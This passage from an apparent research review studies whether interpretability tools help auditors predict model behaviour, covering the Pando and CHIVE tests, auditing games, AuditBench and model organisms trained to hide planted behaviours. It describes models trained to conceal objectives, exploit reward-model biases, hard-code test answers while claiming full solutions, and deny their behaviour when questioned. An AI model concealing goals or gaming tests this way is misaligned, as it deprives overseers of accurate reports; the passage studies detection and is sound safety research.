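The proof starts from the best predictor, which chooses the more likely answer. If "yes" has probability $\eta$, this predictor is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The readout changes $\eta$ to $\eta'$, so it cannot raise accuracy by more than the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$. Pinsker's inequality limits $|\eta' - \eta|$ to the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average divergence is the conditional mutual information.

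A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats, less than 1 per cent of the information in a coin toss. The limit is mainly useful when the information is zero. For example, if the model's explanation already determines the decision, no readout can help, however much the readout alone reveals about the decision. Even an informative readout may not produce a gain. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9, the predictor would have answered "yes" anyway.

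### Pando: recovering a hidden rule

A team at Carnegie Mellon University controlled what prompting could reveal by training the models in *Pando* to explain their answers truthfully, falsely or not at all. Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B that answers yes-or-no questions in one of three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every case has ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. A randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of these fields determines the answers. In the policy scenario, a rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

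For each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, the team fine-tuned 20 models, or 720 in all. It trained some models to add a truthful reason to their answers, naming the fields in their rule. It trained others to add a false reason, taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one, and trained the rest on the answers alone. The team kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95 per cent of held-out cases.

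In the test, GPT-5.1 receives ten random cases with the model's answers, along with the output of at most one tool on those cases, and writes a possible rule behind the answers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases. The score is the percentage of those 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the model's. For the prompting baseline, the team started the model's reply with its answer followed by "because" and let the model continue.

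| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

The gradient method estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each input token's vector changed slightly, then adds up the effects for each field. Relevance patching is similar but uses different rules to trace effects back through the network. The SAE method lists the features that most influence the answer, with their automatic labels.

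Asking models to explain themselves worked better than any tool when they answered truthfully, but worse than having no extra information when they lied. Relevance patching helped in all three groups. SAE features never helped, and four other ways of selecting the features gave similar results. Tools that traced circuits or read predictions from the middle layers did not reliably help either.

Relevance patching helped most with rules that used two fields, where it raised accuracy from 83.9 to 90.4 per cent. With four-field rules, no method got much above 60 per cent, because predicting decisions requires knowing the thresholds as well as the fields. Relevance patching still helped GPT-5.1 identify the fields in these rules, raising its F1 score from 34 per cent without a tool to 57 per cent. With only three examples, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when models gave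 false explanations or none.

These gains also depend on the predictor. The team tested a program that used no interpretability tool. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes, with the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. It scored 77.1 per cent on models without explanations, about halfway between GPT-5.1 alone and GPT-5.1 with relevance patching. On models that lied, it scored 78.5 per cent, almost the same as relevance patching. Part of the measured uplift may therefore come from GPT-5.1's weaknesses in searching for rules.

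Predictors given a tool did not see the model's explanation. The table therefore compares using a tool with asking the model, whereas the mathematical limit applies to using a tool in addition to asking. The team also had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours improving a predictor that started with both the explanation and a tool. After 78 experiments, the best version reached 80.6 per cent on the two scenarios not used for development, compared with 79.2 per cent for relevance patching. The agent tried SAE features during this work but discarded them.

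### Which fields the readouts track

The team then tested whether each readout distinguished the fields a model's rule used from those it didn't. For 80 car-buying models, they scored each of the five two-valued fields using each readout. The gradient score was the total effect of the field's tokens, and the SAE score was based on the active features whose labels mentioned the field. They calculated how much of the variation in scores each of three factors explained: which field it was, what value it had, and whether the rule used it.

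After the other two factors, whether the rule used a field explained a further 55.5 per cent of the variation for relevance patching, 19.0 per cent for ordinary gradients and 0.1 per cent for the SAE method in the table above. The logit lens, which converts activations from the middle layers into predicted tokens, mainly reflected which field it was (46.8 per cent), and whether the rule used the field explained only 2.3 per cent.

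A separate analysis of all ten fields tested how well each method's scores distinguished models that used a field from models that did not. Scores from the two gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79 for every field. The SAE scores had an average AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance.

One model's rule was to buy a car if it was used. When the model was given a used BMW, relevance patching scored the car's condition highest. One SAE method listed some features for condition, but also features for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. Such features can be active whenever a text mentions their subject, so a reader cannot tell which ones affected the answer.

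Because the SAE scores relied on labels, the chance-level result may reflect poor labels as well as poor features. In *AxBench*, features chosen by label did much worse than features chosen with examples. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuning might have changed the model's activations. When the team mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to limit such changes, SAE features still gave no consistent benefit.

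### CHIVE: predicting the effect of a prompt edit

A fine-tuned decision tree may be an unusual target for an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues ran an uplift test on behaviour that nobody had planted, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It adapts the measure from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which scores an explanation of one answer by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs.

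CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of which came from real users. A language model flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that can detect it in a single response. An agent then tries to find the cause by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collecting 30 new responses for each version and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause.

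Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The 50-point and 15-point cut-offs described earlier determine which claims count as true or false. For example, the claim about renaming the parameters is true. The false claims are about edits that the agent thought worth trying, so a predictor cannot dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

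The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the tool conditions, it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- **Activation oracle:** a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input.
- **Natural-language autoencoder (NLA):** a model trained to describe an activation in words, so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.
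- **SAE:** the 15 strongest features at each chosen token, with their automatic labels.

All three had helped researchers find behaviours planted by fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B for three different predictors.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
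| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of calls and tokens, having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, and repeating the test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. They also removed the filters that had limited the test to claims with a concrete, reproducible cause, which increased the number of claims about Gemma to 4,433. The tools did not improve predictions in any of these tests.

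### Why the tool outputs did not help

Having a tool changed the predictor's yes-or-no answers on 8 to 16 per cent of claims, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A description can help or mislead the predictor. In one case where it helped, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a finished program) during an early run, calling it a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimisation and never mentioned decompiled code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate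 from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, such as xqc, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. The predictor had answered correctly without the NLA.

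The predictor needed a statement that one thing caused another. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to look for such statements in the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims. It found one for only 3 claims (0.6 per cent). Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 per cent.

Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so they contained some information about whether a claim was true. But adding them to the transcript-only forecast improved its AUROC by 0.001, which suggests that the transcript already contained nearly all of that information.

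A readout can therefore be informative without providing uplift. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a judge only the descriptions from four released NLAs, without the original text. The judge predicted fairly well whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with average F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.84. But a judge with the original text might have done as well or better. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the statements in the descriptions contradicted the text or had no support in it, so a predictor that relies on them has to separate useful clues from many invented details.

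The value of a description also depends on how much its reader could have worked out without it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It usually did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. An NLA could therefore help Qwen3-8B but give Opus little or no help.

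Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether better NLAs could reveal what a model would have done under other conditions. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, a judge used an NLA description to predict whether it would have answered differently without the square. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving. Better NLA designs raised scores on most of the other tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about how the model would have behaved under other conditions.

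Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the information is present but current tools fail to report it, or that recovering it may require the network's weights as well as its activations. The results from *Pando* partly support the need for weights, since the methods that helped used gradients, which depend on how later layers process an activation. Circuit tracing also uses information about how later layers process activations but did not help, so access to the weights is not enough by itself. CHIVE did not test gradient methods.

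### Objections to the CHIVE test

The tools in CHIVE could only read activations, although researchers often change activations to test a suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because the correct answer is the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome, and one that could alter activations would run something close to it. CHIVE's findings therefore do not apply to steering or other methods that intervene on a model.

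Anyone who can run the model can test the edit and doesn't need a forecast, which raises a doubt about the task. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat CHIVE as a proxy for cases where auditors can't check the answer. Auditors most need interpretability in those cases, for example when they suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. A benchmark needs checkable answers, so it can only resemble such cases. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable version as a bad sign for the harder one.

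Sam Marks, one of the researchers, largely agrees in the discussion under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study. He considers the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected them to help most where experiments on inputs are difficult. For instance, researchers would struggle to build a realistic test in which a model could kill someone, so they cannot easily vary the realism and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In CHIVE, the decisive cause is always something in the prompt that researchers can edit, which favours a predictor that only reads the text.

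The behaviours may also be too simple. Most are coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. One reader of the post suggested that many CHIVE behaviours reflect correlations in the training data and involve little internal processing for a tool to find. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, but in 4 when it was listed last.

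Anthropic's auditors often use these tools to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it thought a way around its permissions was legitimate. Such a claim may be accurate even if the tool cannot predict the effect of an edit. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that the claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently with a different belief. They recommend treating causal conclusions from these tools as only suggestive. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, do not compare the tool with reading the transcript.

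Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do on CHIVE, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues respond that they can use uplift to compare tools without knowing the best possible score. Uplift works for ranking tools, but if every tool's uplift is zero, we can't tell whether the tools are poor or there was nothing left to predict.

Another of their experiments suggests that Opus 4.8 had not used all the predictive information in the transcripts. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour. On unfiltered claims from new investigations, these models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUROC, respectively, using the same transcripts and no tools. Their advantage probably did not come from special access to their own internals, because Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B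 just as well from the same data.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

Defenders of interpretability tools often say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. CHIVE instead measures whether a tool helps a predictor judge a hypothesis it already has. A tool could be of little help with this and still suggest a cause that nobody had considered.

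Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this happens often when researchers try to explain a known behaviour. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to find the cause of a behaviour, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause. Both models predate the NLA paper, so they could not have memorised its findings. Each model made five guesses at the cause, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

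In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses all ten times, and Opus 4.5 did so six times, the lowest count for any case. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could guess the approximate cause of almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, which would make choosing between hypotheses the harder part.

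However, four published cases are a small sample, and the researchers who described them already knew the causes, so they may have included revealing details. The test also starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools can be useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual, or for suggesting what a fine-tuned model might be hiding.

Researchers could also measure uplift for this use. They would give a language model the same transcripts with and without the readout, allow it the same number of guesses at the cause each time, and count how often each set of guesses includes a cause that a later experiment confirms.

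## Choosing test models with planted behaviours

The tools that gave no uplift in CHIVE had done well in earlier tests, where an investigator had to find a behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. This training can leave clues that a naturally misbehaving model would not contain, so how well a new tool performs depends partly on how its designers build their test models.

### Auditing games

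In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to identify it with a given set of tools. Because the trainers wrote the training data, they can check the auditors' report against it. No such check is possible when an auditor reports that a commercial model has a hidden objective. The trainers can also train many such models and count how often each tool leads to a correct report.

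Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as not sending users to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

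*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAE features were among the evidence that led teams to the answer. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, and a later experiment suggests that the two methods had much in common. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the target model but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who describe this result, worry that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents.

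They therefore repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA trained only on generic data. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it showed in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that when auditors had no access to the training data, those with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time and those without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for their shared cause, and it did not reliably raise the win rate in any condition.

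Several choices favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the invented paper, and its descriptions may draw on that knowledge as well as on the activations. Starting the NLA from a version of the model that was never trained on the documents would separate the two. The researchers also applied the NLA to the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and descriptions from an NLA at a later layer did not mention reward models. When auditors could search the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and adding the NLA did not improve the results.

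### AuditBench

A single test model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one behaviour close to the cheating example, the model hard-codes the expected answers to impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

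The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One method trained the model to imitate answers that a language model had edited to remove the confession. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining the planting methods with the methods of discouraging confession gave four models per behaviour.

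The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0 |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 |
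| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Each rate is based on 896 runs. Its standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent, but it is probably larger because runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. The three best tools lead by far more than this, while the methods without a helper are indistinguishable from plain chat.

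Tools that use activations helped only on some targets. On document-trained models that had learned by imitation not to confess, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On transcript-trained models with the same kind of concealment training, the average changed by about one point. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

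SAEs did help in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and two tools that need no activations raised it to 15.

For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE listed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool supplies relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it. A low AuditBench score may therefore reflect a weak investigator as well as a weak tool. The scoring is also lenient, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right, whereas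 a company would have to look into all ten.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Most planted behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, in which every training example concerns the same subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves a mark on text that has nothing to do with the subject. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions:

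$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{orig}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at position $j$ of text $i$. The researchers converted each average difference into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording what the model predicted next. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. Its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When this difference was added to the activations, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about a cosy cat coffee.

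An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the words, the altered answers and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39 per cent. The first agent gave a correct detailed description for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

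Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always leaning towards baking, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the lean by restoring the original model's value along the direction $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} - P\,(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

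All three models tested then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as they should if the explanation is correct. The third did slightly worse on ordinary text, but restoring unrelated directions also made it do worse, so its result is weak evidence about the lean.

Training on varied chat data, which is closer to how companies train their models, left little or no trace. With narrow fine-tuning, the auditor doesn't need the exact model from just before the fine-tuning. Agents did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version that had no chat training, so the narrow subject was still detectable among all the other changes.

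### Why planted and natural behaviours give opposite verdicts

These traces may explain why the same tools can succeed on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of documents about hard-coded test answers, and an auditor then asks the model for a poem. If the tool's readout includes software tests, a concept absent from the prompt, the auditor has a strong clue that someone reading only the transcript would lack.

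A coding agent that learned to cheat during ordinary training works with test files constantly. Features for tests will be active in both its honest and dishonest runs, and the transcript already mentions tests throughout. To predict cheating, a readout would have to show which of the many concepts in the text will determine the agent's next action. CHIVE posed this kind of problem, because the decisive cause was always something in the prompt.

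Whether the relevant concept is already in the text may matter more than whether someone planted the behaviour. *Pando* used a planted behaviour, but the prompt named every field that a rule could use, and SAE features did not help there either. NLA descriptions were informative about an accidental behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply switched language, although Russian was absent from the prompt.

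No experiment has varied that factor alone. The tasks also differ, since auditors in an auditing game look for an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictors judge a stated cause. Some auditors can also compare the target with an earlier version of the model, which CHIVE's predictors could not do. A researcher could separate these explanations by planting one behaviour and testing the tool twice, once on prompts that mention the relevant concept and once on prompts that don't.

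### The Model Organism Lottery

If traces of training explain much of a tool's success, its score should change when researchers plant the same behaviour in a different way. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models based on two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions.

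The test models came from seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a model that had finished its normal training, using transcripts, documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Each of these three approaches had two versions, one with only the relevant data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise by accident. It repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original training, with less than 2.5 per cent of about 378,000 pairs changed or added to favour the behaviour.

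The researchers also made 96 distilled variants. A distilled model, or student, learns by imitating the answers of another model, its teacher. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, because students that share a starting model with their teacher can pick up its traits even from data unrelated to those traits.

Any method can catch a behaviour more easily when the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models trained to show the same behaviour did so about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. On 435 held-out prompts, the OLMo models mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 per cent of answers, favoured Italian food in 9 to 15 per cent and gave false baking advice in 23 to 31 per cent. On unrelated prompts, trained models showed the planted behaviours in an average of 0.14 per cent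 of answers.

They then compared four tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main results, they applied all four to the difference between the trained model and an earlier version. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The score is the average probability that the logit lens gives to words related to the behaviour, on a general set of chat conversations.

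| Training method | Behaviour rate (%) | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, relevant data only | 74.9 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, relevant data only | 75.2 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the most readable version scores 20 times as high as the least readable, although the least readable one mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the version that was most readable becomes the least readable. A researcher who had chosen that layer in advance would have found all three DPO versions easier to read than both transcript versions. The main results use the best layer for each model, which gives the tools an advantage they would not have if the auditor did not know the answer.

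No ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and model families. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. On average, judgements using activation oracles were correct 41.1 per cent of the time for trained models, but only 10.8 per cent for the integrated versions. Distilled students averaged 16.3 per cent, and those with DPO-trained teachers averaged 5.6 per cent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that makes a model easy to interpret, and that a student avoids this because it is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers.

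Chance differences in training do not explain the spread in scores. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores changed little. But the cake models were already hard to interpret, so the check is less informative than it would be for the submarine models.

Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they gave too little valid signal. They tested SAEs on 12 Gemma models by counting active features whose labels related to the planted behaviour, and set a noise threshold by scoring models for behaviours they did not have. On unrelated prompts, only one of the 12 models exceeded the threshold, with 6.2 per cent of features against 5.7. On military prompts that left out submarines, all five submarine models exceeded it, so the features are informative to someone who already knows which subject to ask about. The experiment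 used a single SAE with 16,384 features, and a larger one might do better.

### Choosing how to plant the behaviour

A benchmark for the cheating probe could use a coding model fine-tuned on documents about agents that rewrite their tests. This choice is the most likely to overstate the probe's performance, especially if the benchmark also includes the original model for comparison. It can also overstate the performance of methods that use no activations. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80 per cent of document-trained models, probably because a model trained on documents about itself readily writes more of them.

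Mixing unrelated data into the training set is the usual way to weaken these traces, but the evidence that it works conflicts. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces greatly. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed equal amounts, and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo models. Mixing made the behaviour harder to read in two pairs, made it easier in two, and made no difference in four.

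The strength of the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the relevant data fixed while adding other text, and the planted facts were less firmly established in their models as a result, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the strength equal. They also trained their document-trained OLMo models on at most 1,440 examples, whereas Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents. The shorter training may have left less of a trace for mixing in other text to remove.

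Integrated training and distillation from a DPO-trained teacher make harder tests, and distillation needs much less computing power. But harder tests aren't necessarily more realistic, and using only the hardest models will bias the results against the tools. Nobody knows which method best imitates misbehaviour that arises by itself. A benchmark should therefore plant each behaviour in several ways and report the results for each method separately.

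### Matching the strength of the behaviour

If test models aren't matched for how often they show the planted behaviour, a tool tested on a model that cheats in 80 per cent of runs may look better than one tested on a model that cheats in 30 per cent. Very frequent behaviour can also hide a tool's value. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, so a tool could add little.

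Matching has limited precision. With 435 prompts and a rate near 30 per cent, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so two versions can differ by about six points by chance. Builders also need to measure the rate before training. The OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 21 per cent of its answers to military prompts before it was trained to do so, and a tool that detects submarines in the trained model may partly be detecting this existing tendency.

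Test models need a separate check for the planted behaviour on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues used instructions instead of training to make some models show the behaviour. Activation oracles did very well on these models, but the behaviour had leaked into up to 12.5 per cent of answers to unrelated prompts, which makes the high scores hard to interpret.

### Checking what questioning reveals

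If the coding model admits to cheating when asked, the elicitation confounder will inflate the tool's score on a benchmark that scores it alone, while a benchmark that measures uplift will show little or none. Builders can measure how often the model confesses and train it not to, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. In AuditBench, tools that use activations did worse than plain chat on the models with the stronger concealment training, even though such training might seem to favour those tools by making it less effective to ask the model directly.

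Whether a planted behaviour counts as hidden also depends on how thoroughly the builder questions the model. Szablewski and colleagues gave a language model the test models' answers to 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviours, and it usually could not identify the behaviour. They excluded the document-trained submarine models because their answers revealed it. But this check involves no follow-up questions, and an auditor who asked about naval history would soon notice the submarines. The check may therefore overstate how much an activation tool would help a determined questioner.

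*How to train your model organism* also measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions its planted bias. The test models were medical models trained to favour certain answers because of a patient's sex, age or race. An auditor without interpretability tools performed better when the reasoning mentioned the bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). Without this measurement, a builder can't tell whether a tool failed or the reasoning had already revealed the bias.

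### Keeping the model otherwise normal

Training can damage a model in ways that are not measured by how often it shows the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* therefore compares each test model with the original model on general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations. For reasoning, a judge tries to tell which of the two models wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and 50 per cent accuracy means the judge cannot tell them apart. For activations, the paper decodes words from the average difference between the two models' activations and counts how many relate to the planted behaviour.

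Damage to a test model can make interpretability tools look either more or less useful than they are. Some of *Pando*'s released models, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. This makes questioning look less useful than it would be with a normal model, so interpretability tools look better by comparison. But damage can also hide a behaviour from a tool. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Results on the medical models were mixed. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the sex bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

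Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in chat data to reduce activation traces, but this can create a different artefact. In all six comparisons on the medical models, it made the written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. The medical models had almost no activation trace to remove, so the chat data introduced this artefact without a benefit. Builders should measure the trace before deciding whether to mix in chat data.

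DPO did less damage to medical accuracy than training on example answers for all three biases. Researchers can undo some of the remaining damage by merging, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{orig}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

At $q = 1$ the merged model is the trained one, and at $q = 0$ it is the original. For one model with the age bias, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers essentially unchanged, while capability and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as planted. A tool that found nothing in such a model would look poor even though there was little bias to find, so builders have to measure the behaviour again after merging.

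## Testing against failures of agents and fine-tuned models

Planted behaviours are stand-ins for the failures that companies want to catch, which arise while an agent works or as a side effect of training. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 tested internal readouts against such failures. Four had weak or mixed results and three had favourable ones, but the studies predicted different outcomes and compared the readouts with alternatives that varied widely in strength.

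### Steps, runs and models

A readout can predict whether an agent's next step will be wrong, whether a whole run will fail, or whether a model has a bad tendency after training. For the coding agent, these predictions would be about one edit, one of the 500 repair tasks, and a new version of the agent.

A readout that classifies individual steps correctly may still mispredict whether the whole run fails. An agent can make a bad edit, notice the error and undo it. A run can also fail without any decisive step, because the task was too hard for the agent.

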